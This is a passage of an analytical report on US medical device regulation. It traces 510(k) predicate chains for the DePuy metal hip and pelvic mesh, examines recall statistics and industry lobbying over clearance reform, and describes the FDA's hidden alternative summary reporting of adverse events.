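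Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, used FDA records to trace the ancestry of the ASR XL, the version with the largest sizes. They followed it back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 cups and 15 heads and sleeves, to three metal hips from before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. RAPS reported that all three had gone out of use long before because their recipients needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips.

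The latest links are easy to follow in the FDA's files, and one measurement shows how far the design moved.

| FDA clearance | DePuy device | Diameter of the head |
|---|---|---|
| October 2000 | Pinnacle metal liner | 28 mm |
| December 2000 | Pinnacle metal liner, larger version | 36 mm |
| August 2005 | ASR cup system | 39 to 55 mm |
| July 2008 | ASR XL cup system | 57 to 63 mm |

The predicate for the first liner was DePuy's older Ultima metal cup, according to *DePuy Pinnacle Metal-On-Metal Acetabular Cup Liners*, Innolitics' online copy of the FDA file. Another Innolitics file specifies that DePuy intended the first liner only for 28-millimeter heads. The FDA cleared the 36-millimeter version 28 days after receiving the application, according to 510k Database's *K003523 DePuy Pinnacle Metal-On-Metal Acetabular Cup Liners*.

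DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) then cited both liners as predicates for the ASR, along with a competitor's metal hip, made by Wright Medical, that came in larger sizes. The jump from 36 millimeters was therefore less abrupt than it looks in the table. For the ASR XL, DePuy listed seven predicates and submitted no clinical data. It described the change as simply adding cup sizes and said this raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness, according to Innolitics' *DePuy ASR XL Modular Acetabular Cup System*. The largest head more than doubled in diameter in less than eight years.

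Ardaugh and his co-authors found that no single older hip had combined the ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large head. DePuy could cite a separate predicate for each feature, without anyone having to test how the features worked together. According to RAPS, the researchers called this use of separate predicates a "split predicate."

In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales, which records hip replacements and any repeat surgery, reported that about 13 percent of patients with the DePuy hip implant had needed another operation within five years. That was more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy had withdrawn the implant in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and recalled it worldwide in 2010.

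The 13 percent figure is a five-year rate published in 2010, so it must rest partly on patients who had their operations by about 2005 and can't come from the sizes that the FDA cleared in July 2008. The 2005 clearance of the basic ASR design was therefore probably the more important decision. The 2008 clearance extended a design that was already failing elsewhere.

A hip like this was eligible for 510(k) clearance because it belonged to one of the Class III types grandfathered in 1976. Makers of those types could keep using the 510(k) route until the FDA either required approval applications or moved the type to a lower class. Congress told the agency in 1990 to finish making those decisions, but 19 types remained unresolved in December 2012, according to Ardaugh and colleagues. The Institute of Medicine attributed the delay to a lack of resources. DePuy benefited from the delay, but nothing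 in these accounts shows that device makers caused it.

Because the FDA had cleared the hip rather than approved it, patients could sue over its design. Thousands did, according to *Thirty-Eight Years and Counting*, a 2015 law journal article. After they sued, reports emerged that DePuy had known about the high failure rate well before the recall.

### Surgical mesh

Surgeons have used synthetic mesh to repair hernias since the 1950s. Manufacturers later sold it for pelvic organ prolapse, in which the organs sag into the vagina. Some women who received the mesh had infections, perforated organs, or mesh that wore through the vaginal wall.

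Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017), in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, used FDA records to trace the clearances of 61 devices back to two products: Mersilene, a mesh surgeons had used for hernias since 1954, and the ProteGen Sling of 1996, which had since left the market. None of the 61 applications contained evidence from a clinical trial. For 29 meshes that later went through randomized trials, the first results appeared a median of five years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after.

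In 2012 the FDA ordered manufacturers to study the meshes they were already selling. Of 119 orders, 79 ended with the manufacturer taking the product off the market and 26 with a change to its intended use. By March 2017 only seven studies were recruiting patients, and none had reported results. Withdrawing a product protects future patients, but women who already have the mesh learn nothing more about their risks. Heneghan was an expert witness in a device lawsuit at the time, though anyone can check the clearance records he used.

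*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the predicates of the 77 surgical meshes, of all kinds, that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical new mesh had 33 ancestors over seven generations but cited only one of them directly. In the whole network, 97 percent of the devices descended from six meshes sold before 1976.

Of the 74 new meshes with a traceable predicate, 12 descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for flaws in design or materials. The new meshes may not share those flaws, since a company might cite a recalled mesh for its fabric when the fault was in a plastic ring, but the public records had too little detail to check. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and Zargar and Carr found no clinical data in the FDA's public files for any of them.

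### What the Institute of Medicine concluded

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine whether 510(k) clearance protected patients and promoted innovation as well as it could. In 2011, the institute's committee answered that, with some exceptions, clearance was never intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness. It added that clearance could not become such an evaluation while the standard remained "substantial equivalence to any previously cleared device."

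Its reasoning was that comparing a device with a predicate can show the device is safe only if somebody has evaluated the predicate, and nobody had done that for most devices.

The committee did not conclude that the devices on sale were unsafe. It did not believe that there was a "public-health crisis," and it thought that long use in medical practice gave "at least a level of confidence" in the older devices. It had no good evidence of widespread harm, but it also found that surveillance was too poor to support confident conclusions about how devices on the market perform, so such harm could have gone undetected.

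The committee concluded that the information needed to determine how FDA reviews affected innovation did not exist. This weakened manufacturers' claim that the reviews stifled new products, and the opposite claim just as much.

The committee advised against spending more money on improving 510(k) clearance. It wanted the FDA to collect the data needed to design a replacement that would cover devices before and after sale, and it wanted Congress to enact that replacement, which Congress has never done.

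### What recall counts can and cannot show

The FDA sorts recalls into classes, numbered in the opposite order from device classes. A Class I recall is the most serious, for a product with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

Zuckerman and colleagues (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, looked up how each device on the FDA's list of high-risk recalls from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. Of 113 recalls, 80 involved devices the FDA had cleared through 510(k), 21 involved approved devices and 8 involved devices exempt from review. The researchers concluded that the review process needed reform.

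According to Pharmaceutical Processing World, AdvaMed replied that other research, including one report with industry ties, showed that cleared devices had a good safety record. The industry argues that very few cleared devices ever have a dangerous defect and that devices that go through the stricter route do worse.

The best support for the first part comes from the Institute of Medicine's review. Maisel's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* found that 92.6 percent of the devices cleared from 2003 to 2009 had not been recalled within five years. Many recalls also had causes that a clinical trial before sale would be unlikely to detect, such as manufacturing errors, which accounted for 29 percent of recalls, about as many as design problems.

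The FDA clears many more devices than it approves, so cleared devices would make up most of any list of recalls even if they were safer. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, therefore started with every device that reached the market by either route from 2008 to 2017 and followed each one until the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
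|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Average per year | 2,825 | 31 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

As in Zuckerman's result, cleared devices account for most of the devices with a Class I recall (93 percent), but they also make up 99 percent of all the devices. After allowing for time on the market, Dubin's team found that an approved device was 2.7 times as likely as a cleared one to be recalled at some point and 7.3 times as likely to have a Class I recall. At these rates, about 22 cleared devices and one or two approved ones from an average year would eventually have a Class I recall.

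So the industry is right that Zuckerman's percentages don't show that clearance is more dangerous than premarket approval. Dubin's figures don't show that it is safer either, because the FDA sends the riskiest products to premarket approval. Suppose heart implants would have a Class I recall 10 percent of the time if the FDA merely cleared them and 5 percent of the time if it required clinical studies, while the figure for wheelchairs and other ordinary devices, which are cleared, is 0.5 percent. Approval would then halve the recall rate of heart implants, yet approved devices would still have ten times the recall rate of cleared ones.

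Devices are also counted differently under the two routes. A significant change to a cleared device requires a new 510(k) application, so the new version counts as another device. The maker of an approved device instead files a supplement to the original approval, and any recall of a later version counts against the original. The median number of supplements per approved device ranges from 6.5 to 50 across studies. Dubin's method therefore compares approved devices, including all their later versions, with single versions of cleared devices.

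Counting supplements as separate devices can reverse the result. Dubin and colleagues discuss an earlier study that counted nearly 6,000 approved devices in nine years, probably by including supplements, and estimated a 0.45 percent chance of a Class I recall, lower than the 0.8 percent for cleared devices in the table. Neither method is clearly right. Many supplements only change a label, so counting each one as a device makes approval look safer than it is. Others change the product in ways that matter, and MedTech Dive reported on a study that linked supplements to a 28 percent higher risk of recall.

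Comparing cleared devices with each other avoids some of these problems. Maisel found that Class III devices like the DePuy hip made up 5.6 percent of recalled 510(k) devices but 1.7 percent of the rest. Life-sustaining devices were also overrepresented among the recalls. This suggests clearance works tolerably for most products and worst for the small group that Congress never meant to keep eligible for it.

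In 1995 the industry requested review by private organizations paid by the manufacturer, and in 1997 it got part of what it asked for. In Maisel's data, these organizations had reviewed 9.9 percent of the recalled devices and 7.3 percent of the others. This is only weak evidence that paid reviewers were more lenient, because the gap is small and Maisel did not adjust it for the type of device.

Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. Many are minor corrections, and a company may recall a product when the chance of a malfunction is below 1 percent. Some harmful products are never recalled. Of the 400 older meshes in Zargar and Carr's network, manufacturers had recalled only three for flaws in design or materials. Yet mesh for prolapse caused injuries serious enough that the FDA moved those products to Class III in 2016. A low recall rate can mean that devices are safe, or that nobody has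 connected the injuries to the product.

### Devices whose predicates had been recalled

Two studies in JAMA in January 2023 asked whether trouble passes from a predicate to its descendants.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined the 156 cleared devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44 percent) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. They then compared devices that had used recalled products as predicates with matched controls, and found that the former were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later. The uncertainty is wide, from 3.6 to 11.4 times, but even the low end is a large difference.

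The other study, Schmitt (2023) in *Expert*, covered 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. About 11 percent later had a Class I or Class II recall, and 6.1 percent of those recalled devices had cited a predicate with a recall. That 6.1 percent is far below the first study's 44 percent, but the first study included only devices with the most serious recalls.

Eric Henry, an adviser to device companies at the law firm King & Spalding, told Schmitt that he was not alarmed. He argued that a manufacturer usually fixes the problem behind a recall, so a later device may copy the repaired version. A recall can also result from a change made long after the predicate went on sale, and the new device might not share that change. Henry still advised companies to keep watching their predicates for problems after their own devices go on sale.

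His objections are reasonable. Recalls could also cluster in families without any defect passing from one design to the next, if some kinds of device, such as ventilators, are prone to recalls or some companies have poor quality control. The sixfold difference is still useful to a regulator because, whatever the cause, a recalled predicate is an easy-to-check warning sign that a new device needs a closer look.

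There is still little evidence about most cleared devices. The 2025 paper *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites a random sample of 1,000 cleared devices, of which only 17.5 percent had any published research. It also cites a finding that 4.3 percent of cleared devices relied on a predicate with an ongoing recall.

Premarket approval would not have prevented all of these failures. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) reports that Rita Redberg, one of the researchers who traced the DePuy hip, wanted high-risk devices to go through both premarket approval and randomized trials, because approval doesn't always require such trials. The JAMA study of high-risk approved devices that RAPS covered in August 2026 supports her concern. Of 193 devices, 10.4 percent had at least one Class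 I recall, and 72 percent of the recalls had causes that predated approval. The main studies behind the approvals followed patients for a median of six to nine months. The DePuy hip's high failure rate became evident in the Australian registry after nine months, so a typical approval study might have ended just before anyone could see it.

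## 2009 to 2016: The failed attempt to replace 510(k) clearance

By 2009 the FDA was hearing opposite complaints about 510(k) clearance. Device makers said reviews had become unpredictable and were driving jobs overseas, while consumer groups and some insurers thought unsafe devices were getting through. That September the agency commissioned the Institute of Medicine to study the process. The study cost $1.3 million, according to *Concerns with the Institute of Medicine's Review of the FDA's 510(k) Process*, from Senator Tom Coburn's office.

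The FDA also reviewed the 510(k) process and published more than 60 proposals in August 2010. Today's Medical Developments' *AdvaMed Files Comments in Response to FDA's Proposed 510(k) Changes* summarizes AdvaMed's written reply. AdvaMed supported better training for reviewers, more guidance on particular types of device, and an easier de novo route for new low-risk products. It opposed both limits on which predicates a company could cite and a new "Class IIb" of moderate-risk devices with extra requirements.

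AdvaMed also objected to giving the FDA more power to withdraw clearances, warning of a "domino effect." If the FDA withdrew one infusion pump's clearance over a fault, every later pump that had cited it as a predicate might lose the legal basis for its own clearance, even if it didn't share the fault. This is a real problem with clearing devices by comparing them to earlier ones, and it gives a regulator a reason to leave bad predicates alone.

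In January 2011 the FDA settled on 25 actions and referred seven of the most disputed questions to the Institute of Medicine. AdvaMed's David Nexon told a Senate committee that the association was pleased the agency had dropped some of its original proposals. He did not say which ones (Nexon 2011, *A Delicate Balance*), so the FDA's decision to drop them can't be traced to AdvaMed's objections.

### The campaign against the panel

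The referral required the Institute's 12-member panel to answer questions that the industry cared about a great deal. Two months before the panel reported, Hall and Stensvad (2011) argued in *A Failure to Comply* that the FDA could not legally use the panel's advice.

Their argument rests on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which bars agencies from using recommendations from a panel of the National Academies, the Institute's parent body, unless the panel's membership is "fairly balanced" for the task. Courts had accepted narrow membership for narrow technical questions, but Hall and Stensvad thought this panel needed a wide range of members because the FDA had asked about innovation as well as safety. The panel had five doctors, three lawyers and several academics, but no patients and nobody who managed a device company, invested in one or routinely prepared 510(k) applications. One member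 had spent almost twenty years at Public Citizen's litigation group, and nobody on the panel held the opposite view.

They wanted the Institute to hold back its report until it had fixed this. They warned that once FDA officials had read the report, nobody could know whether it had influenced them, and companies could challenge any later reform in court.

The legal argument had a weak point, as Hall and Stensvad acknowledged, because the law largely lets the Academies judge whether a panel is balanced. The practical complaint was stronger. The Institute had put industry executives on other panels, and Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the FDA's device center, had told Congress that this one lacked inventors, investors, industry representatives and patients. But two of the panel's lawyers had worked for device makers on regulatory issues, according to FaegreBD Consulting (2011), and its chairman,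 David Challoner, had been on the board of a device manufacturer.

Ralph Hall also had industry ties. The paper listed his current positions, at a law firm and as chief executive of MR3 Medical. It did not mention that he had been an executive at the device maker Guidant and had worked for an industry lobbying group, as the Associated Press later found (Perrone 2018). AdvaMed had cited Hall's research on recalls in its Senate testimony that April, but there is no evidence that AdvaMed asked for the paper.

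In June 2011 the Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, petitioned the FDA to declare that it could not use the panel's advice. The FDA refused in February 2012, saying that judging the panel's balance was the Institute's job and that the panel was balanced anyway. Newberger (2012), in *FDA Denies Washington Legal Foundation Citizen Petition*, pointed out that the refusal made little difference by then, because the FDA had already rejected the panel's main recommendation for other reasons. The campaign may still have made the report easier to dismiss. Coburn's office, for example, used the panel's membership to question whether taxpayers had got their money's worth.

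### July 2011

On July 29, 2011, the Institute recommended that the FDA stop investing in 510(k) clearance and develop a new framework. Hardly anyone expected this. Seaman, who covered the story for Reuters, had called many people beforehand, and none of them knew what the panel would say (*FDA Balks at Medical Device Shakeup*, 2013).

The FDA (2011) responded the same day. It welcomed comments on the report and planned a public meeting, but Shuren said the process "should not be eliminated." The Associated Press's *Experts Say Medical Device Review System is Flawed* (2011) called the disagreement highly unusual because the agency had asked for the advice.

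AdvaMed's president, Stephen Ubl, said the report's conclusions did not deserve serious consideration. In a fuller, more measured statement in September, which appears in Health Imaging's *AdvaMed maintains opposition to IOM 510(k) report*, the association called the proposed replacement an "untried, unproven, and unspecified new legal structure" and argued that the real problems were slow reviews, unclear data requirements and inconsistent requests for information.

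Nexon had given the Senate figures on the delays, which he attributed to FDA data:

| Average per 510(k) application | 2002 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Days until a decision | 97 | 116 |
| Days the company spent answering FDA questions | 19 | 51 |
| Rounds of review | 1.4 | 1.9 |

If the first row includes the second, the FDA's share of the time fell from 78 days to 65, and the whole increase was time companies spent answering questions. This fits Shuren's Senate testimony of November 2011, in which he said that the FDA was working faster while total times rose. He accepted part of the blame, saying that staff turnover at the device center was almost double that at the drug center, that reviewers had too little training, and that some of their data requests were unnecessary or inconsistent. He also blamed companies for submitting poor applications.

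AdvaMed was therefore right that reviews had become slower and less predictable. But faster reviews would not have addressed the panel's objection to untested predicates. AdvaMed also said the panel had acknowledged that there was no evidence that clearance failed to protect patients, but it left out the panel's explanation that surveillance was too poor to tell.

Its complaint that the panel offered nothing workable was fairer, because the panel had no replacement ready and the FDA would have had to review thousands of devices a year in the meantime. One member, William Vodra, said the panel did not want to shut the system down overnight and was thinking about what the country would accept by 2046, according to California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*.

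AdvaMed supported some of the recommendations, including an easier de novo route, a program to check the quality of 510(k) decisions, and quick decisions on the old Class III device types, such as metal-on-metal hips, that were still being cleared through 510(k). In 2018, however, AdvaMed told Perrone that the panel had "failed to provide any meaningful recommendations."

### Did the FDA need persuading?

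The FDA had its own reasons to keep 510(k) clearance. It had spent more than a year planning improvements to the process, and replacing it would have required new legislation.

Cost was another obstacle. The Associated Press put the FDA's cost of a premarket approval review at about $800,000 per device. Reviewing the roughly 4,000 devices cleared each year this way would have cost $3.2 billion a year, about seven times the device center's 2016 budget. The panel did not propose reviewing every device this way. Challoner thought better tracking of failures could replace much of the testing done before sale, but nobody had worked out what such a system would cost.

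Shuren also defended the process in November 2011, when he testified to a Senate committee. Its chairman, Tom Harkin, wanted all high-risk devices to go through premarket approval and thought it "absurd" that a dangerous device could still serve as a predicate. Shuren repeated that he would keep 510(k) clearance, although he was willing to discuss when a predicate should stop being available.

The FDA was also under heavy pressure from the industry's side. Lawmakers had spent the previous year questioning its officials about slow reviews, and since January 2011 it had been negotiating with manufacturers over the next user fee agreement. In *The Institute of Medicine Report on the FDA 510(k) Device Clearance Process* (2011), Arnold & Porter considered the panel's larger proposals unlikely to succeed in Congress anyway, because many members did not want new rules that opponents could portray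 as bad for innovation and jobs. The opposition came from both parties.

The test for traced influence is not much help here because it depends on finding a rule that changed. AdvaMed wrote in 2010 that "wholesale changes" were not needed, and none followed. When an industry asks for things to stay as they are, its lobbying, the agency's preferences or inertia could each produce the same result. The FDA's own preference best explains why it rejected replacing 510(k) clearance, and political pressure made that preference easy to act on.

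### The 2012 law

The clearest case of industry influence came a year later, over the narrower question of whether a company needs a new clearance when it changes a device the FDA has already cleared.

Under FDA guidance from 1997, a manufacturer that gives its infusion pump a new battery decides for itself whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it thinks not, it puts a memo in its own files and starts selling the new version. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on 510(k) Device Modifications*, the FDA worried that companies were applying for a new clearance only when a change did affect safety, rather than whenever it could. In July 2011, two days before the Institute's report came out, the agency published draft guidance that would have required companies to submit many more changes for review.

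In October AdvaMed warned that the draft would increase 510(k) submissions by 300 to 500 percent (FDAnews, *Guidance Threatens Huge Jump In 510(k) Filings, AdvaMed Warns*, 2011). That would mean 16,000 to 24,000 submissions a year instead of about 4,000. The estimate came from AdvaMed's own survey, so it calls for some caution, but even a much smaller increase would have strained a center that already had a backlog.

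*Digest for H.R. 5651*, a summary of the House bill to renew the user fees, then cited the same figure as a reason to make the FDA withdraw the draft. Congress included the order in the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012. According to Morgan Lewis' *What Is the Device Industry Getting for Its Money?* (2012), the act also made the FDA go back to the 1997 guidance and report to Congress before writing another draft. The FDA could not issue a final version until a year after that report.

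This counts as traced influence, and it is unusually easy to follow because the industry's number appears in the lawmakers' summary. The FDA might have backed down anyway. Shuren said the center had never meant to force more applications and planned to issue a revised draft in response to the complaints, according to Citeline's *CDRH Plans To Redraft Maligned 510(k) Modifications Proposal*. But Congress went further than a redraft by taking control of the timing away from the agency.

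AdvaMed followed up with a white paper in June 2013, described in *AdvaMed Outlines Wishlist for New Changes to 510(k) Process* (Gaffney, 2013). AdvaMed asked the FDA to keep the 1997 guidance, with some clarifications, and to continue relying on manufacturers to judge which changes matter through their internal quality systems. In February 2014 the FDA told Congress that the 1997 guidance should remain "mostly unchanged" and promised to clarify some terms and explain the role of quality systems. *In Major Victory for Industry, FDA says Existing 510(k) Guidance to Remain* (Gaffney, 2014) reports that patient and consumer groups had generally wanted stricter rules. The agency did not publish a new draft until August 2016, five years after the first.

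The 2012 Act also tightened the least burdensome rule. The 1997 version already limited the FDA to asking for necessary information, and Congress now defined "necessary" as the minimum required to support the agency's decision. Congress again left the standards for approval and clearance unchanged. Seven months earlier, Shuren had told Harkin's committee that the FDA had applied this rule when it decided not to ask for clinical data on the DePuy hip. He said that other kinds of information might have revealed the failures and that the decision "turns out not to have been the right call." The House summary lists reaffirming the rule among the bill's aims but doesn't show who asked for it. Industry probably influenced the change, but nobody has traced that influence.

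Manufacturers also got the easier de novo route that AdvaMed had requested in writing. Previously, the maker of a new low-risk device without a predicate had to file a 510(k) application and have the FDA reject it before requesting a low-risk classification. The Act lets the company request one directly. This change also meets the test, but the FDA wanted it too, so AdvaMed's request probably made little difference.

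Some of the Act went against the industry. Congress let the FDA move a type of device into a stricter class by order instead of full rulemaking, and told it to analyze recalls systematically. The agency could also order surveillance of a device when clearing it or at any time afterwards. A proposal to add "job creation" to the FDA's mission failed. But Harkin didn't get a ban on recalled predicates. The Senate had passed its version of the bill 96 to 1 and the House had passed its own 387 to 5, according to the Republican Study Committee (2012).

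### The Cures Act and the 2018 proposals

In August 2015, AdvaMed's lobbyists met FDA officials to discuss the association's priorities for the year. The trade publication Inside Health Policy obtained an FDA memo of the meeting, which Perrone later described. The memo records that the two sides had "worked together" on parts of the 21st Century Cures Act, a large health bill then moving through Congress. The bill became law in 2016 and directed the FDA to emphasize the least burdensome means of reviewing devices and to train its staff in that approach.

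Perrone concluded that manufacturers had gained a legally binding tool for challenging requests for data. The FDA replied that people had misunderstood the rule, which it said was meant to remove outdated burdens and did not change the agency's standards.

The memo is better evidence of access than a lobbying report, because it comes from the regulator and describes joint work on a specific bill. But it does not trace the training requirement to the industry, since Perrone does not quote a request for it or say which device provisions the two sides worked on. The FDA also had its own reasons to want the requirement. In 2011 Shuren had admitted that his staff applied the least burdensome rule inconsistently, and his plan already included more training, so by 2015 the industry and the agency may simply have agreed.

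In November 2018 the FDA proposed changes to 510(k) clearance that would push manufacturers to compare new devices with more modern ones and adopt newer safety features. Its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, called this the most significant modernization of the process in a generation. The FDA announced the proposals one day after more than 50 news organizations published a joint investigation of device safety, though it may have been preparing them for some time.

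In 2019 the FDA opened an optional route for some well-understood types of device. Their makers can show that a product meets set performance criteria instead of testing it directly against a predicate. In 2023 the agency published draft guidance that advised companies to avoid predicates with known safety problems. Neither step ended the use of old predicates, and substantial equivalence is still the legal standard.

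## 1997 to 2019: Malfunction reports kept out of the public database

Under 510(k) clearance, most new devices still reached patients without clinical trials, which made reports of failures after sale more important. But from 1997 to 2019 the FDA let some manufacturers send many of their reports to a file that doctors and patients could not search.

The FDA called this arrangement alternative summary reporting. A manufacturer asked the agency to exempt a device from the rule that every event needs its own report, and described the kinds of event it wanted to summarize. If the FDA agreed, the company sent a spreadsheet of those events every quarter, half-year or year instead of reporting them one by one, and they did not appear individually in MAUDE.

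Each event took up one line of the spreadsheet, mostly in codes. An ordinary report also includes a written account of what happened, and codes are a poor substitute for it. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices and Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program for Manufacturers* (2017), a line with one code for corrosion and another for an electrical fault could mean that the corrosion caused the fault, that the fault caused the corrosion, or that the connection was unclear. The FDA's own staff could consult the description in the company's original request.

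The exemptions covered serious injuries as well as malfunctions, if they were well-known risks of particular devices. Companies still had to report deaths individually. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* gives one exception, for sudden cardiac deaths in patients who had received certain surgical heart valves at least five years earlier.

### Why the FDA wanted summaries

Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, described the program's origin in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a March 2019 KFF Health News investigation. After scandals over unreported device problems, companies faced possible criminal penalties, and thousands of reports began arriving every month. The FDA had about 15 people to review them. Many reports were so similar that Kessler called reading them one at a time "mind-numbing." He took the idea of summaries to the agency's lawyers and then to manufacturers.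 With the summaries in a spreadsheet, a reviewer could quickly spot a new problem or an increase in a familiar one.

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) described the program as "championed by the industry." Both accounts can be true, since a company had to apply for its exemption and saved paperwork if it got one. Kessler was defending his own idea two decades later, but GAO's 1997 finding that the FDA had no systematic way of handling its reports supports his account. The program does not count as traced influence without a written industry request from before it began, and the shortage of staff explains it well enough.

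The secrecy is harder to explain. Kessler said the list of exempt devices was public at first, and he was surprised to learn that this had changed. The FDA said the spreadsheets were incompatible with MAUDE, but it eventually published them as separate files, and it is not obvious why it couldn't have done that years earlier. Until then, an outsider had to file a freedom of information request to see them, which could take up to two years. Few people knew there was anything to request. Even Robert Califf, who had been the FDA's commissioner, told KFF Health News he had never heard of the program.

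### What a surgeon could learn about staplers

A surgical stapler cuts tissue and seals it with staples. If it fails to seal a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death. Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix when a stapler locked up. He searched the FDA's public database for similar failures and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

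According to figures the FDA later gave KFF Health News, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the closed database, which only the FDA and the manufacturer could read. A surgeon who searched MAUDE could therefore see about 0.8 percent of the total.

Surgeons couldn't see most of the near misses, although reports of deaths remained public. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, had reported more than 250 deaths involving staplers or staples since 2001.

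The exemptions also distorted comparisons between brands, so they could help a company sell its products as well as save it paperwork. Medtronic used them for stapler reports until July 2017, but Ethicon, the other major manufacturer, said it never had. A hospital that compared the two in MAUDE would have seen a partial record for Medtronic and a fuller one for Ethicon. Christine Posin, a former manager at a device company, said sales representatives could print the public reports for a doctor and leave out the rest.

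After Medtronic's exemption ended, its public reports of problems with staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, probably mostly because of the change in reporting. These figures exclude problems with staplers, which Medtronic reports separately.

The program's best defense is that the FDA had the information. One of its officials, S. Lori Brown, used the nonpublic file for a 2004 journal article, which counted more than 5,100 stapler reports in 28 months. But the agency began a review of stapler safety only after the investigation came out in 2019, and it later reclassified the devices to increase oversight. Some of the new AI laws also use confidential reporting, which works only if the regulator acts on the reports, because no one else can see them.

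Staplers were an extreme case, but the FDA received many nonpublic reports overall. Manufacturers sent it about 431,000 alternative summary reports in 2014, according to FDA data that KFF Health News obtained. The FDA's public files contain about 864,000 device records for the same year, which suggests that roughly a third of all reports were not public.

### Exemptions for lawsuits and registries

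The FDA created other exemptions for events that manufacturers learned about in bulk. When thousands of patients sued over a product, its maker could file one public injury report and send the agency a spreadsheet of the injuries alleged in the lawsuits. A similar exemption covered registries, the databases medical societies use to track patients with a certain kind of device. An FDA spokeswoman confirmed that the agency had created the registry exemption without public notice or a regulation.

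KFF Health News found single filings that covered hundreds of patients:

| Device | Source of the events | Events in one filing |
|---|---|---|
| Pelvic mesh | Lawsuits | Up to 1,175 injuries |
| Da Vinci surgical robot | Lawsuits | About 1,400 injuries |
| Sapien 3 heart valve | Registry | Up to 297 deaths or 1,800 injuries |
| MitraClip heart device | Registry | Up to 347 deaths or 1,000 injuries |

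In 2017 eight mesh makers sent the FDA nearly 12,000 injury reports this way. Companies generally had to report deaths individually under alternative summary reporting, but the registry exemption let them report deaths in batches. Edwards Lifesciences, which makes the Sapien 3, had filed more than 1,800 patient deaths as summaries since 2016.

The companies had reasonable arguments for filing summaries. Edwards said that they prevented duplicates when several sources reported the same event. Abbott, which makes the MitraClip, said the registry had removed patients' identities, so the company couldn't tell whether it had already reported a case. Lawsuits also produce allegations with little medical detail, some about injuries from many years before, and thousands of nearly empty reports might not have helped anyone. But one mesh injury report in MAUDE covered 1,175 patients, so anyone counting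 reports would have greatly undercounted the patients.

The FDA did not always show these reports to its own advisers. In February 2019 it told an expert panel about 476 adverse events in 2017 involving a certain type of pelvic mesh, but did not mention nearly 12,000 reports from lawsuits, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*. The lawsuit reports covered more types of mesh, so some may not have been relevant to the panel's question. The agency said they had too little detail to tell. It still ordered the makers of that type of mesh to stop selling it.

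### How journalists exposed the program

In 2016 the Minneapolis *Star Tribune* reported that Medtronic had used summary reports to hide problems with Infuse, a product for growing bone. In November 2018, ICIJ and its partners showed that breast implant makers had reported thousands of apparent injuries in filings the public could not see. After the FDA disclosed more cases, that number passed 350,000. The March 2019 investigation revealed how many other devices had exemptions.

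The FDA announced in May 2019 that it would close the program and formally closed it in June. Shuren explained the decision in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. The FDA had granted 108 exemptions since 1997. It revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions, which covered dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes, and posted the old data online. It also ended a separate spreadsheet arrangement for silicone breast implants, according to RAPS's *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting*.

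The FDA had begun to revoke exemptions in 2017, before the journalists' coverage, and it required companies that kept theirs to file a public companion report each quarter with the number of events. In the first nine months of 2018, the agency still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports through the program, so about four-fifths of these reports concerned patients who had been hurt. The press coverage probably had more effect on the old records than on the program's closure. The FDA had previously released those records only in response to information requests.

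Sources give different dates for the start of the program. Shuren's date of 1997 is the most reliable, because Medtech Insight's *FDA Quietly Sunsetting Summary Reporting Program For Adverse Events* cites a September 1997 report that the program was starting with about 30 companies. Kessler put the launch in 2000, the year the FDA issued written guidance on it. The published data start in 1999 and end in April 2019, two months before the program formally closed.

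The totals differ too. The FDA's data page gives "over six million records," while KFF Health News later gave 5.7 million reports, possibly because manufacturers sometimes updated earlier reports and the FDA posted both versions. There were therefore fewer separate events than records, although the FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting Data Files* refers to "over 6 million events." The 1.1 million figure in much of the 2019 coverage counts only reports since 2016. Adding MAUDE's companion reports to any of these totals would count some events twice.

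The data the FDA released in 2019 included codes for what went wrong with each device but not for what happened to the patient. The agency added the patient codes in February 2022.

### From a 2007 law to a fee agreement

A new program had been running for almost a year when the old one closed. It originated in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, in which Congress told manufacturers of lower-risk devices to report malfunctions in quarterly summaries. This applied to Class I devices and to Class II devices that are not permanent implants and do not support or sustain life. Congress let the FDA continue to require individual reports for any type of device if public health required it. In March 2011 the agency used that exception for all the device types covered.

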